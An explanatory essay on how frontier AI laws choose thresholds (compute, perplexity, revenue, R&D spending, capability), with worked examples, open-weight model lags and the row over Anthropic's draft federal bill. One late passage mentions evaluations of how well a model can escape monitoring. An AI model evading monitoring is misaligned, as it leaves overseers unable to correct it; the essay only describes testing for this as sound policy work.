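Pachocki proposed replacing compute with perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text and comes from the same calculation as the model's loss. Companies would agree on limits and wait to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR, who doubts that perplexity is exactly right but considers it "directionally much better than just compute", because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. A developer that finds a better method gets a lower loss, and therefore lower perplexity, from the same compute.

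Kaplan's figures show that loss after pretraining (the main training run, before reinforcement learning) can miss differences in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests weren't identical for every model, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is almost a year of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

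### Revenue arrives late

Customers pay for a model after it exists, so revenue trails capability even when the two are closely linked. California adds a further delay by using revenue from the previous calendar year. If a frontier developer's sales grew tenfold a year, from $20 million in 2027 to $200 million in 2028 and $2 billion in 2029, the law would count only the $200 million throughout 2029.

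If the growth is smooth, the developer's sales over the previous 12 months pass $500 million in late May 2029. It enters the heavier tier on January 1, 2030, when it is already selling at a rate of about $5 billion a year. With worse timing, a developer that earned $499 million in one year could earn almost $5 billion in the next without having to write a safety framework.

Under the FRONTIER Act's monthly count, the same developer would pass the $50 million revenue test in May 2028 and, if it had also spent $1 billion on AI, would join the large tier on June 1. That is 19 months earlier than in California, partly because the Act's revenue threshold is lower.

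Changing the dates would not help with a laboratory that has investors but few customers. Developer B has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, more than twice D's, and has $60 million in annual revenue. Its sales reflect when it chose to sell. Revenue can also mislead in the other direction. A carmaker with $50 billion in sales that trained one mediocre model just above 10^26 operations would join the heavier tier from the start, with the same duties as A.

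Revenue is a better measure of who can pay for compliance. It is the weakest of the three measures for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, because a developer can have no sales when its model becomes dangerous.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI companies as companies, without first deciding which models are dangerous. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending avoids most of the delay of a revenue threshold, since a laboratory that raises $5 billion in January and plans to spend it on such work that year is covered in January.

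One argument for a spending threshold is that companies change more slowly than models. Lawmakers can keep track of the five or ten leading American firms without knowing how each one trains its models, whereas a compute threshold needs revision every time training methods change. Another argument is that a high spending threshold exempts small firms and saves the regulator's limited expertise for the companies that most need oversight.

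Their second argument is that rules triggered by one model's properties can miss risks that no single model poses on its own. A foreign government might steal the secret of a new training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. Two models might also be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weaker model trained on unpublished data about them.

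Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. A developer may update the same model every few weeks, with no obvious point at which it should file a new report. Under an entity-based rule, the developer would report at regular intervals on any new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report between those dates whenever it made a decision likely to increase those abilities or tendencies substantially.

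Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a rule for the biggest spenders. The first is that companies might divide their spending among several legal entities, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating connected firms as one, and an attempt would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. The second is that the rule would miss models well behind the frontier if they became able to help with biological weapons. They accept this second objection and admit that they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime if only a few trailing firms are involved, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many.

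The rule gives mixed results for the invented developers. A spends about $10 billion a year and is clearly covered. D, which every American compute threshold misses, spends exactly $1 billion, so the rule would cover it if it spent one dollar more. B spends about $667 million a year and would not be covered, although its model is larger than D's.

Spending also becomes a worse measure of danger over time, for the same reason that compute does. If the total cost of reaching a capability fell sixfold a year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost $167 million next year. The actual fall should be slower, because staff and failed experiments don't get cheaper that fast. Spending should remain useful for identifying the leading developers, though, because companies at the frontier tend to spend their savings on going further.

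*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would cover. It includes the decision about which companies SB 53 should apply to among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already make the objection about trailing firms pressing. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

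These gaps are shorter than the delays in some of the laws. A developer growing tenfold a year can pass $500 million in sales seven months or more before it enters California's heavier tier. By then, people could probably download a model as good as the one it was selling when it passed that mark.

A follower also needs less compute than the leader did. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the requirement falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. If a leader used 2 × 10^26 operations, a follower that matched it six months later would need about 8 × 10^25, provided that it had learned the same methods. The follower's model, which anyone can download, would then be under the American threshold even though the leader's was over it.

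The gaps are averages over benchmarks, and developers can train models to do well on benchmarks. They also leave out closed models that companies haven't released, so the leading companies are further ahead than the gaps show. Even so, an ability that only the richest laboratories have today is likely to be freely available within a year. A stricter tier of rules for those laboratories would give the public a few months' warning and some tested safeguards to copy, but it wouldn't stop other developers from gaining the ability. An American threshold also has limited force against a developer in China, however well it measures danger.

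### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The choice between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations became a political argument in the autumn of 2026. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, as frontier models.

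David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On November 30 he added that the 10^25 threshold is about one hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

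Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

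Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the company's published proposals into legislative language, left out some of what it wanted, and was shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino had addressed details and missed the central problem. None of this answers Sacks, who objected to how many companies the bill would reach. His objection is compatible with that of the safety advocates, who thought the bill would do too little to those companies.

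Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks's second statement, undercut its main number, the factor of 100. If most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceeded 10^25 by less than a factor of ten. A threshold of 10^26 would then have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, while 10^25 might have caught many of them.

These efficiency gains also support part of Sacks's argument. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in chips, and a startup that can raise that much may have trouble paying for the duties as well. It is unclear whether such a startup would be building anything very dangerous yet. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 10^25 operations in December 2026 would achieve what took 3.6 × 10^26 in December 2024, more than any model had used by then. The best models of 2024 have been in public use for two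 years without causing a catastrophe.

That reassurance is temporary because, on the same assumption, 10^25 operations will achieve in about 15 months what takes 10^26 today. A threshold that is too low for current dangers could be about right by early 2028, and Sacks's word "eventually" applies to the risk as much as to the paperwork. Adding a spending test like the FRONTIER Act's would protect the startups, but it would also exempt a dangerous model that was cheap.

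### Capability as the trigger

The closest equivalent to medicine's risk classes would be to base duties on what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write and regularly update a definition based on the abilities these laws are meant to address.

The EU AI Act already contains a version of this idea. It defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and a provider that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model lacks these capabilities. But this comparison is a poor test of danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models come out. A definition closer to the medical one would list dangerous abilities and apply to any model that has at least one of them.

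Regulators can put a device in a class before anybody builds it, because the class depends mainly on the type of device and its intended use. The next implantable pacemaker, for example, will be in class III. But a general-purpose AI model has no single intended use to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which properties should cause alarm.

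They also see a perverse incentive, because a developer has a reason not to test for dangerous abilities if finding one brings heavier duties. By contrast, a device maker can't lower its product's class by skipping a test. An AI law could remove most of the incentive by making the tests compulsory for every developer above some other threshold, but that threshold would have to be based on compute, spending or something similar.

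Capability scores are too imprecise for a sharp legal line. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale of difficulty, to score models that haven't taken every test. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% range from 133.0 to 138.0, which is as wide as about four months of progress at the frontier. If the law applied from 135, nobody could be confident which side of the line the model was on. Scores also differ between versions of the index, with o3 getting 149 on Anthropic's and 147 on Epoch AI's. A legislature would have to specify which version it meant and how long a model may spend on each question.

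A general score is also weak evidence of any particular danger. A higher score makes it more likely that a model is more capable, but ten extra points could come entirely from mathematics. A legal definition tied to one test could need replacing within a year or two, because tests become less useful over time. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that METR's older benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has mostly stopped distinguishing between the best models.

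As Radar Digital describes it, Anthropic's alternative to a single number would test what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building successor models is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. These tests would measure risk far better than compute does, but most of the results would come after training.

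Protection against theft can't wait that long, so a regulator has to rely on a forecast. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and a developer could supply such a prediction before a large run begins. But the prediction might be far off. The three Sonnet models gained 10 points with almost no change in loss, which is eight or nine months of progress if a point means about the same on both indexes. A developer could meet the security standard for the model it predicted and end up with a considerably more capable one, unless the law required a new forecast before each major round of reinforcement learning.
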